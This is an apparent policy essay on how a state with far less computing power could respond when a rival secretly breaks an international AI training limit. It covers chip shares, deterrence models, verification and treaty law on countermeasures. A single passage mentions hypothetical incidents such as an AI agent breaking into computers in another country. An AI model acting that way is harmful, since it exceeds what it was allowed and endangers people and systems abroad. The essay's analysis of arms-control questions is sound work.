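# When a wronged state lacks the compute to answer an AI breach in kind

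## What is an answer in kind, and which states lack the compute for one?

Several proposals for the international control of AI would have rival states limit how much computing power anyone may use to train a single system. No such limit binds any state today. An agreement of this kind would need a response to cheating, and rivals usually respond with reciprocity, meaning that when one side stops complying, the other does too. An answer in kind, or in-kind response, repeats the act that broke the agreement. For AI, the state that kept to the limit would resume or expand its own training. That response may have little effect if the cheating state owns most of the chips.

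Suppose two states agree that neither will train an AI system with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations used to measure the size of a training run. The leader has seven times as much computing power as the lagging state. Two years later, inspectors at the leader's data centres find chip-hours missing from its declared work. They were used for a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP, twenty times the cap, which still has some weeks to go. The lagging state can start its own run, but that will finish long after the leader's. It can also block exports that the leader needs, break into the data centre's networks, put its missiles on alert, or protest and do nothing more.

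Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. A training limit is an agreed ceiling or pause on training, usually set as an amount of compute, and a breach is an act that breaks it. A state that gives notice and leaves under the agreement's own terms commits no breach, even if it then trains a system the limit would have barred. The wronged state is the one that kept the limit while its partner broke it. In the invented case, only the new training run would be an in-kind response. The export ban, the intrusion and the missile alert are cross-domain responses, meaning responses in a different field from the breach. A cross-domain response is not necessarily an escalation, which is a move to a more harmful or less controllable kind of conflict. A modest tariff crosses domains but hardly escalates the conflict, while bombing the data centre does both.

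This story assumes working inspections. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how these might work. Each data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, a verifier re-runs some of the declared work, and the owner then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. They think verification is feasible given strong political will, though most of the methods still need years of research. Their report covers catching a violator and deliberately leaves enforcement aside. Even good inspections would not settle what the wronged state can usefully do after a breach is detected.

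### Why reciprocity needs two capable sides

Two nuclear-armed rivals have no police force above them. What holds a bargain between them is largely each side's expectation that its own cheating would end the other's restraint. Game theorists model the situation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides choose in every round whether to keep the bargain or break it. Let R be what a state gains per round when both keep it, T what it gains by breaking while the other keeps, and P what it gains when both have broken, with T larger than R and R larger than P. Suppose the wronged state answers any breach by dropping the limit for good. The cheat then gains T − R once and loses R − P in each later round. If it values every coming round at a fraction δ of the one before, cheating does not pay as long as

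δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the made-up values T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is one half. A government that cares about the next round at least half as much as about the present one will keep its word.

The threat depends entirely on P, the payoff after the agreement has collapsed. For evenly matched states P is low, because each then faces an unrestrained equal. A leading state facing a lagging one may still do fairly well after a collapse. If its P is 2.5, the threshold rises to 0.8, and only a very patient government is deterred. If P reaches 3, the threat has no force, because the leading state does as well without the agreement as with it. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured P for AI training.

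The effect of a response in kind therefore depends largely on why the leader signed. If it wanted to slow a competitor who was catching up, a response that leaves the competitor far behind does it little harm. If it feared losing control of its own systems, a renewed race could hurt it even if the other side never catches up, because rushing makes accidents more likely on both sides. In that case, a response in kind does threaten the leader, but it exposes the wronged state to the same danger. A leader that has just broken the cap in secret has also given some evidence that it does not consider that danger very serious.

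A legal right to answer in kind does not give the lagging state the compute to do so. Agreements and treaty law often provide, in some form, that a breach frees the wronged state from its own promise. But the state still has the same chips, so the release helps only as far as those chips let it train above the cap. In the invented case, suppose the lagging state could manage 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a useful time. It could then train at three times the cap, while the leader has already reached twenty times the cap. If the cap had been higher than anything the lagging state could reach, the release would gain it nothing.

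### Who holds the compute

There is no official register of the world's AI chips, so every national share is an estimate based on customs records, company accounts and satellite images. As of October 2026, *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, puts the American share of AI compute since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, including chips that China makes itself. Customs records show declared shipments, but researchers have to infer whether the chips are working in a particular country.

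Older estimates and those built by other methods give similar shares. Epoch AI counted clusters of AI chips and gave the United States about three-quarters of world performance in May 2025 and China 15%. The two sets of figures do not show a trend, because a count of known clusters and a reconstruction from trade data can miss different things. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data on clusters through July 2025, cautioned that the Chinese numbers cover only verified systems and should be read as a lower bound. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which measures the chips' electrical power instead of their speed, puts China's share at around 11% and assumes it will rise to about 15% by 2031.

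AI chips can also be in one country and their owner in another. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes chips to the companies that own them, wherever the chips are and whoever rents them. It calculates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This figure covers the companies' chips worldwide, so it does not confirm the 72% above, which covers machines on American soil. Location and ownership both matter for a training limit, because inspectors need access to a place and a government's orders reach the companies under its jurisdiction.

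The largest uncertainty on the Chinese side is smuggling, which the ownership data exclude. *Geopolitics of AI* also reports Epoch AI's estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all Chinese compute. One H100-equivalent is the peak computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI estimated the quantity in two ways, from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from evidence of their resale inside China, correcting for false allegations and unreported cases. The two distributions overlap substantially but are not identical. The directly documented flow is far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam,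 India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China, and said that this almost certainly understates the flow.

Chinese factories cannot soon close the gap. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip is also much slower, so Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. That puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's total, and at most 6% within the uncertainty range. The tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Huawei's main chip of 2025 used processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of such parts to run out during 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's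 through 2028. These figures compare the chips' rated speed. Weaker software probably makes the real gap wider, though Huawei does better on memory bandwidth per dollar and in linking many chips into one system.

US export rules also affect which states lack compute. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report of 20 November 2026, cites US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Nvidia's H200 remains the most advanced chip China may buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers have ordered few while they try to build their own supply. Four days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened the rules again and extended them to data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes the measure as an interim rule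 that also puts chip exports to several other countries under closer scrutiny.

According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The article argues for keeping US export controls. Under a training limit between the two countries, the United States would be the state most able to break the limit, and it would also have a large say in whether China could match the breach. It can also cut off the computing capacity China rents abroad just when China would want to use it to respond.

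Still, "lacks the compute" is a matter of degree. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company disclosures and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the total at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, which would therefore hold a little over one million. A run that took a month on Colossus 2 would take more than a year at Horinger. But if 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of China's total, the whole Chinese stock at the end of 2025 was around two million. China might therefore match one very large run by diverting a large share of its chips from other work and joining many sites together, which Scher and Thiergart expect to become easier as distributed training advances. It could not keep matching a leader that used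 its full stock. China may therefore be able to respond in kind to a limited breach but not to a large one.

A state short of compute can also copy a stronger model's abilities through distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the stronger one's outputs. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 on a White House memo accusing Chinese actors of distilling American systems on an industrial scale and at a fraction of the cost. The memo did not say that Beijing endorsed this. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, which a leader that trains in secret need not provide. People in the Chinese industry also do not seem to regard distillation as a full substitute for chips. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the US State Department under President Biden, told the newspaper that heads of top Chinese laboratories complain openly of too little compute, and that some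 doubt they will ever catch up.

### Short of chips, strong elsewhere

China is the lagging state with the widest choice of other replies. It has the world's second-largest economy and supplies minerals that chip makers and arms makers need. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. But each country depends on the other's supplies, and *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to supply shocks in semiconductors. A trade fight over a broken training limit would therefore hurt China too, possibly by further reducing its supply of chips.

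Russia's case is starker. The headline estimates don't list its compute separately, so whatever it owns falls within the roughly 18% held outside the United States and China, a share that also covers Europe, Japan, India and the Gulf states. It has no chip designer comparable to Huawei and no cloud company comparable to Amazon, and American export controls have kept it from lawfully buying leading AI chips since 2022. If a larger power broke a training limit, it would not be worried by Russia's freedom to train in response. Russia does, however, have one of the two largest nuclear arsenals in the world. When Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their joint declaration was about nuclear war, which News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) quotes them as saying "cannot be won and must never be fought". A wronged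 state with Russia's mix of assets has few options between a protest and a military threat. It can mount cyber operations and sabotage, and it can withhold some commodities, but it has nothing like China's range of commercial pressure.

Some smaller states host suppliers that the leader cannot quickly replace. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. South Korean companies dominate the memory used with those chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. None of these countries could answer an American or Chinese breach with a comparable training run, but each could, in principle, stop deliveries.

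Such a stoppage would cut off future chips but not affect installed ones. Future chips matter a great deal, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI gives for the whole world's stock. A supplier's refusal could therefore badly hurt a leader's plans for the following year, but it would not affect the run that caused the quarrel. The supplier would also suffer heavily. Taiwan and South Korea sell to American chip designers and rely on American military support, which makes a boycott of the United States hard to imagine except in extreme circumstances. They could act more freely against a Chinese breach, but Washington already has them withholding many of the parts in question, so threatening to withhold those parts would add little.

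### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two governments whose compute matters most, have begun to talk about AI but have not yet addressed the amount of training. In Geneva in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times, American officials raised the danger of losing control of AI systems, but the Chinese delegation treated it as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, said that Beijing tends to see a trap in any American proposal to restrict a capability. That suspicion has some logic for a state with less compute, because a limit could keep it behind and it would have little means of retaliating if the leader cheated. In Peru that November, the two sides did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, a promise that either can keep or break regardless of how many chips it has.

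A White House fact sheet from a September 2026 summit announced a regular US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due by November, and a channel for each side to alert the other to serious incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. The fact sheet did not specify which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. Specialists interviewed by VOA were thinking mainly of accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country or an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital by mistake. They expected only modest results in November. Shortly before that meeting, Bessent said the dialogue would include an exchange of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US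 and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The November meeting took place in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this agreement in any written statement from the talks. Xi's reported words were broader. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that he called for working together against security risks and keeping AI under human control. Trump told reporters on 20 November that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with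 Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content, timing or application. Neither KJZZ nor VOA mentions a formal session of the new dialogue.

None of these understandings caps training, so a government could double its largest training run without breaching them. They set no threshold in FLOP, provide for no inspectors and specify no consequence for cheating. The incident channel might help a state ask about a suspicious run before it reacts, though the governments have not said they would use it that way.

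Cross-domain responses are already part of the dispute over chips. After the American rule of 16 November, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter. An economist told The Straits Times that Beijing should not respond with new controls on rare earths, because they would destroy the trade truce.

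## How long would a matched response take, and would the threat be believed?

The length of a training run is the total number of operations divided by the combined speed of the chips. A run of 10^27 FLOP on 500,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second (about 40% of an H100's peak speed), lasts about 58 days. On a fifth of the chips, it lasts about 289 days. The hypothetical breach of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would take 116 days on five million such chips, and a lagging state with a seventh as many would need 810 days to repeat it.

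The wronged state also starts late. It has to detect the breach, check that the evidence is sound, make a political decision, pull chips off other work and prepare the data. If all this takes 90 days from the start of the leader's 58-day run, even a state with 500,000 chips of its own finishes 90 days behind, and a state with 100,000 finishes 321 days behind. Faster detection would save both states the same number of days, which would be most of the stronger state's delay but only a small part of the weaker state's.

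If the weaker state's stock of chips doubled every six months and it added every new chip to the run, the 289 days would shrink to about 195. For China, such growth depends partly on chips that the United States can refuse to license. These figures also assume that the chips work together as well as the leader's do, which is optimistic for a state that has to link many smaller sites.

### One run or a whole programme

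A state's share of the world's compute doesn't reliably predict whether it can match a particular run, because states can commit different fractions of their chips. If a state has a fifth as many chips as the leader and commits half of them, it uses as many as a leader that commits a tenth. A leader that cheats in secret has good reason to use only a small fraction of its chips, since inspectors would notice a large diversion more easily. The lagging state may therefore be able to match the breach that inspectors find.

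Matching later runs is harder. The leader in this example still has nine tenths of its chips free. The lagging state could match a second run of the same size only by taking every remaining chip from its companies, armed forces and scientists, and it could not match a third run.

Developers also need compute for the many smaller experiments in which they test methods before the final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The newsletter Gradient Flow argues that chip shortages slow Chinese laboratories' cycles of trial and correction, which produce a significant share of model improvements.

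A state that put half its chips into one run for most of a year might end up with a comparable model. But it would have given up many of the experiments that lead to the next model, while the leader continued its own. A threat to match one run is therefore easier to believe than a threat to keep racing. Yet in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the long race after the breach is the main deterrent to cheating.

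### Copying and cheaper methods

A lagging state does not have to repeat every operation in the leader's run. If better algorithms halved the number needed, the 289-day run would take about 145 days. The lagging state would sooner match a fixed target, such as the model that broke the limit. But the leader can usually adopt the same algorithms, so they don't necessarily narrow the gap to its next model.

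The shortage of chips has so far left Chinese developers only months behind American ones. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single scale, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models trailed them by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

US government tests give similar figures for 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, roughly matched the overall capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. A compute gap of about seven to one has therefore coincided with a capability gap of well under a year.

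Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are an even cheaper substitute. From January to May 2026, the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. In cyber capabilities the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Chinese companies lead this category, so these models may help a state such as Russia more than they help China. Russia could download a Chinese model instead of training its own, though it would still need chips to run it.

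In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) argues that this open ecosystem lets China innovate close to the frontier despite its shortage of compute.

The size of the lag depends on the test. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the model tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking of Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). But British and American government testers found it significantly worse than recent frontier models at cyber tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

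One explanation is that distillation may copy a stronger model's ordinary answers better than its hardest skills, a possibility raised in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum, compares public with private benchmarks and concludes that public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that the outside services used to run open models in private tests may degrade the models' performance and so exaggerate the gap.

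All these lags arose while the leading companies were selling access to their models. A secret run would offer no such access, so the wronged state could be further behind than these lags. Stealing the weights would be the quickest substitute, but that would be an intrusion into the leader's computers rather than an in-kind response.

In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, China steals both algorithmic secrets and finished weights but stays three to six months behind through 2028. The group's *Why America Wins* attributes the lag to compute. As a forecast, the scenario is weak evidence of what theft would achieve. Anthropic also calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models, though it competes with Chinese developers and wants to preserve the American lead.

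### How long the window stays open

A matching run that finishes late might still be worth starting if it finishes within the response window, the time between the start of a breach and the point when a response can no longer restore the wronged state's position. The window matters most in a breakout, a breach intended to gain a decisive lead before the other side can respond.

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models such a window for a leader and a lagging state that both pause AI development. The paper is a preprint from November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

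Gan puts each country's AI on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 it automates machine-learning engineering, and at 1 it surpasses human scientists in every field. The lagging state starts six months behind and advances in two ways. Its own research depends on its compute and on how much its existing AI helps. It also gains from diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader, which closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. In the simplest version, with a gap G, own research a and a monthly diffusion rate δ, the lagging state's speed is

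a + δG.

Now suppose the leader halts. Diffusion is fast at first but fades as the gap closes, until the lagging state has to cover the last stretch almost entirely by its own research. The time it needs to catch up is

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a).

This is why a six-month lag can take 12 months to close. In Gan's full version, where research speeds up over time, diffusion supplies 81% of the lagging state's progress at the start. The state's own research is only as productive as 1.7% of the leader's compute would be.

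Both figures are based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, not on measurements. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from those judgments and calculated the diffusion that would produce them. In the simpler version, an eight-month lag with the same catch-up time would lower the share of diffusion from 80% to 58%.

During a pause, both countries' capabilities stay where they are but their compute keeps growing. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months. Since quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, research capacity doubles every year. A state that starts cheating later therefore begins from the same place with more chips. The lagging state's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 months after two years, though the visible gap in capabilities has not changed.

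These figures apply when the lagging state cheats. They give the time a paused leader has to detect the breach and restart before it loses its lead. For the case where the leader cheats and the lagging state has to answer, Gan's main example simply assumes a window of 12 months.

Gan also tries a version in which a leader's breakout becomes decisive once it has made as much progress as the first 12 months of full-speed development. The window then shrinks from 12 months at the start to 7.02 months after a year and 3.86 after two. Governments that saw the window closing might consider a preventive attack because waiting looks worse, but players in the model can only pause, advance or restart.

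That calculation does not include the lagging state's own compute. The leader needs 3.86 months to get too far ahead to catch, and a restart within that time counts as a full response, however slowly the lagging state then trains. This is generous to a state short of chips, because its 289-day run would still have almost six months to go when the window closed, even if it had begun on the first day of the breach.

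Gan's baseline also favours the leader. If the lagging state breaks out at the start of a 36-month pause and the leader doesn't respond until the end, the lagging state overtakes it for a while. But the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. A cheated leader can therefore respond very late and still finish ahead, unless its rival does something irreversible with a temporary lead. The model gives a cheated lagging state no such protection.

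### When restarting is worth it

Game theorists call a threat credible if carrying it out would be the better choice when the time came. Once the leader is caught advancing, the wronged state can restart its own development or keep waiting. Restarting wins back some chance of controlling the outcome, but it costs money and makes a catastrophe more likely.

Gan gives survival a value of 1 to each country and control over the outcome a further value of 4. In a race each country can expect half of that control. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The four payoffs follow:

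| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival never answers | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Restarting pays because 1.0 is more than 0.6. More generally, a wronged state restarts if

(1 − p₂) × s × Z > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁) × Y.

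Here s is its share of control in a race, Z is the value of control and Y is the value of survival. The costs of developing and pausing are c and d, and the probabilities of catastrophe are p₁ when one country advances and p₂ when both do. The left side is the control it can expect to win back, and the right side is the extra cost plus the extra danger. In the baseline, the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.8. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration and says there is no evidence to guide the values of survival and control.

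The result is very sensitive to how dangerous a race would be. In Gan's separate simulation of the whole course of development, a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. If the danger in the game were that high, a leader that caught its rival cheating would prefer to keep waiting. Its threat to restart would therefore not be credible, and no amount of monitoring could deter a breach.

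Safety research during the pause makes a later race more survivable, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race is catastrophic 28% of the time, the threat is credible from the start. But cooperation then offers so little gain that, at the same cost of monitoring, the agreement fails almost immediately.

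If a government signs a training limit because it fears a race, its threat to start one is weak. A wronged state that lags behind has the same problem, and it stands to gain less from taking the risk.

### Deterring a breach, and why close rivals have less time

A credible restart deters only if the wronged state learns of the breach within the window. In Gan's model, findings arrive at random at a rate m per month, so the chance of catching a cheat within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). With the baseline payoffs, a 32% chance is enough to make cheating no better than compliance. A state that cheated anyway would still go undetected through the window 68% of the time, so a wronged state that could not tolerate one successful breakout would want a much higher chance of detection.

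As the window shrinks, keeping the same chance of detection requires more frequent findings, which cost more. Beyond some point, the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. In the baseline, this happens in month 18.9 of the pause, when the window falls below 6.89 months. It would happen in month 14.8 if a wronged leader needed one month to restart, and in month 10.9 if the leader needed two.

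When the window for a leader's breakout shrinks as described above, the lagging state's time to respond runs short first, and the agreement holds only through month 12.4. Gan also tests remedies in the main example, where halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8 and matched safety research extends it to month 25.5.

Although either of two nearly equal rivals could answer the other's breach, Gan finds that they have less time to do so than unequal rivals. If the lagging state has as much compute as the leader, is still six months behind and relies only on its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The progress it makes through its own research grows with its stock of chips and does not shrink as the gap closes. Deterring such a rival takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which at the baseline cost is too expensive from the first day.

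A leader with a smaller compute advantage can make up for it with a larger capability lead. If the rival has equal compute and there is no diffusion, an agreement can start only if the leader is at least 11.6 months ahead, compared with 4.9 months if the rival has a quarter of the leader's compute. If the two countries are also equal in capability, a secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once, so the agreement depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months is decisive, no agreement works at the baseline cost. If it takes 12 months, the agreement can last until month 12.4.

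More compute therefore makes a lagging state's response to the leader's breach more useful, but it also gives the leader less time to respond if the lagging state cheats, and so more reason to doubt the agreement.

### When the leader expects to win

Gan's main example gives each country half of the control in a race, even though one of them is far behind in compute. His paper also tests giving the leader up to 60%. The calculation below applies his formulas and baseline to more unequal shares, and he does not report these results himself.

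For the lagging state, restarting is worth 0.6 × 4s, or 2.4s, where s is its share. The extra cost and danger come to 0.8, so the state restarts only if s is greater than one third. The leader knows that if its own share is above about 0.67, the lagging state will protest but keep waiting.

The leader then has to decide whether an unanswered breakout is better than compliance. The breakout is worth 3.2 regardless of the leader's share, L. Compliance is worth 0.9 × (1 + 4L) − 0.2, or 0.7 + 3.6L, so the breakout is better only if L is below about 0.69.

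An empty threat and a leader tempted to cheat therefore occur together only when the leader's share is between about 0.67 and 0.69. Even then, the leader gains at most 0.1 more by cheating than the roughly 3.1 it gets by complying. On these numbers the compute gap looks almost harmless, because a leader strong enough to ignore the threat has hardly any reason to cheat.

That comforting result depends heavily on the inputs. If the leader values control at 6 instead of 4, and nothing else changes, the upper end of the range rises from 0.69 to about 0.76. If both governments thought that a breakout, with one country advancing alone, added almost no risk to that of a mutual pause, the range would widen to about 0.63 to 0.83.

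The result depends most on a less obvious assumption, which is that the agreement preserves the share of control each country would have in a race. In Gan's model, a leader that would get 80% of the control in a race also keeps 80% by complying. A real agreement might be more equal. It could give both states the same access to new systems, or hold the leader back long enough for others to catch up. If compliance left the leader with only half of the control, complying would be worth 2.5 and the breakout would still be worth 3.2. The leader would then want to cheat at any share, and every share above 0.67 would combine the two problems.

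The model also does not connect shares of control to compute. One could assume, purely for illustration, that control divides in proportion to research capacity and that research capacity follows the square root of compute, as in Gan's model. A lagging state would then need a quarter of the leader's compute for its threat to be credible. With a seventh, about the ratio between China and the United States, its share would be 27% and the leader's 73%, so the lagging state would not restart. Whether the leader would break out depends on whether it values control at 4 or at 6, and nobody knows which is closer.

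### Does a wider gap make agreement easier?

An earlier model is less reassuring about a leader that is far ahead. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft marked preliminary, models two states that can do research in every period. Discoveries come at random, and each one might be transformative AI, which greatly benefits the state that gets it first and harms the other. Research also occasionally causes failures that hurt both states.

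The lagging state can agree to stop its research if the leader shares one older discovery for every new one it makes. If either state breaks the agreement, both go back to racing permanently.

If the everyday benefits of AI are small, a state that is far enough behind gives up racing, with or without a bargain. Stafford and Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard" effect. If the everyday benefits are larger, the lagging state will always race unless it gets something in return, however far behind it is. A bargain then also requires a willing leader, and the leader may be willing only if its rival is close enough to threaten its lead. When the stakes of reaching transformative AI are also high, a bargain is possible only when the gap between the two is moderate, which Stafford and Trager call the "Goldilocks" effect.

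In one example, both states cooperate when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the lagging state prefers to race, and with a lead of three or more, the leader stops sharing. Higher stakes can make the bargain easier to reach, because a leader with more to lose will share with a rival that is further behind to keep it out of the race.

In their model, the leader keeps its word because the lagging state can return to the race. They find that simply paying the lagging state to stay out can therefore fail. Without shared discoveries the gap keeps growing, and once the lagging state can no longer catch up, the leader has no reason to go on paying. The lagging state foresees this and refuses the deal. Sharing discoveries keeps the gap constant, so the lagging state can still threaten to return.

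The two models differ on the distant leader mainly because the leader gives up different things by complying. In Gan's baseline, the leader keeps its advantage under the agreement, apart from the cost of monitoring. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader has to hand over part of its advantage repeatedly, and it can avoid this by cheating. A training limit that only froze both sides would resemble Gan's case, while one that required the leader to share technology or accept a slow loss of its lead would be closer to Stafford and Trager's.

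Their result, however, applies to training limits only by analogy. They measure the gap in discoveries rather than chips, and their bargain lets the leader continue its research until it reaches transformative AI, which a training limit would forbid.

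## What does international law allow a state that cannot respond in kind?

A state that can't match a forbidden training run may still have lawful ways to respond. A protest needs no legal justification, and neither does retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation, such as recalling an ambassador or ending voluntary aid. An export ban can also be retorsion if no treaty obliges the state to keep selling, but most large economies have promised in trade agreements not to ban exports except on limited grounds.

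A state that wants to respond by breaking one of its own promises needs a legal basis. It can look for one in the law of treaties or the law of countermeasures.

### Suspending the training limit

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the general rules on how treaties begin and end. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Under Article 60, a material breach of a treaty between two states entitles the other party to end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. A run at twenty times the cap would almost certainly qualify, but a late report on a small cluster of chips probably would not.

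If the treaty has many parties, those that did not breach it can suspend or end it by unanimous agreement. Any one of them can also suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position. This rule suits arms control and would probably suit a limit on AI training too.

The convention requires written notice and at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. Gan calculates a response window of 3.86 months if a leader breaks out after two years of a pause. Waiting three months would take up most of that window, so a wronged state would probably claim special urgency.

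Suspension releases the state only from the treaty that its partner broke. The state may train above the cap and close its own data centres to inspectors, but it must still honour its trade agreements with the leader.

### Breaking a different promise

A wronged state can suspend its obligations under other agreements with the wrongdoer as a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful but non-forcible act meant to make the wrongdoer comply again. Suppose the lagging state has promised by treaty to sell the leader a fixed amount of gallium each year. It could withhold the shipments, but the promise would stay in force and the lagging state would have to resume deliveries once the leader complied.

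The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in Articles 49 to 54 of its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and arbitrators often treat them as a statement of customary law. *Countermeasures*, the chapter containing Articles 49 to 54, includes the commission's commentary and later rulings.

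The commission decided against requiring a countermeasure to mirror the breach, partly because the injured state may be unable to take the same or a related measure. A state short of compute is in that position. The commission added, however, that a response involving the same or a closely related obligation is more likely to be necessary and proportionate.

The breach must also be real. A state that acts on its own assessment does so at its own risk, and may become the wrongdoer if it is mistaken. The first sign of a forbidden run may be only a gap in a data centre's records. Waiting for better evidence uses up the response window, but an export ban imposed at once may turn out to be unlawful.

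Before taking a countermeasure, the state must call on the leader to comply, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. The commission recognised that the leader may use the warning time to move its bank deposits out of reach. A state may therefore take urgent measures to protect its rights, such as a temporary freeze on assets, before announcing them.

A countermeasure must aim to make the breaching state comply with its obligations, not to punish it. That state has to stop the breach and make reparation, and the countermeasure may continue until it has done both. For a finished training run, reparation might mean deleting the model or paying compensation, but no court has ruled on such a case.

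The wronged state must suspend its countermeasures if the breach has ended and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, unless the leader obstructs the case. A leader could therefore finish its training run, accept a court's jurisdiction and demand an end to the export ban while keeping the model. The wronged state could then ask the court for a temporary order against using the model. An agreement that also banned keeping or using such a model would make this tactic harder, because the breach would continue after training stopped.

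Countermeasures should also be reversible as far as possible. A state can lift an export ban, even if some of the lost trade never returns, but it can't undo the destruction of a data centre. The commission considers that irreparable damage could amount to punishment.

### Companies and allies

A countermeasure may target only the state that broke the agreement. Other countries and private companies may lose business as a result, but they keep their legal rights.

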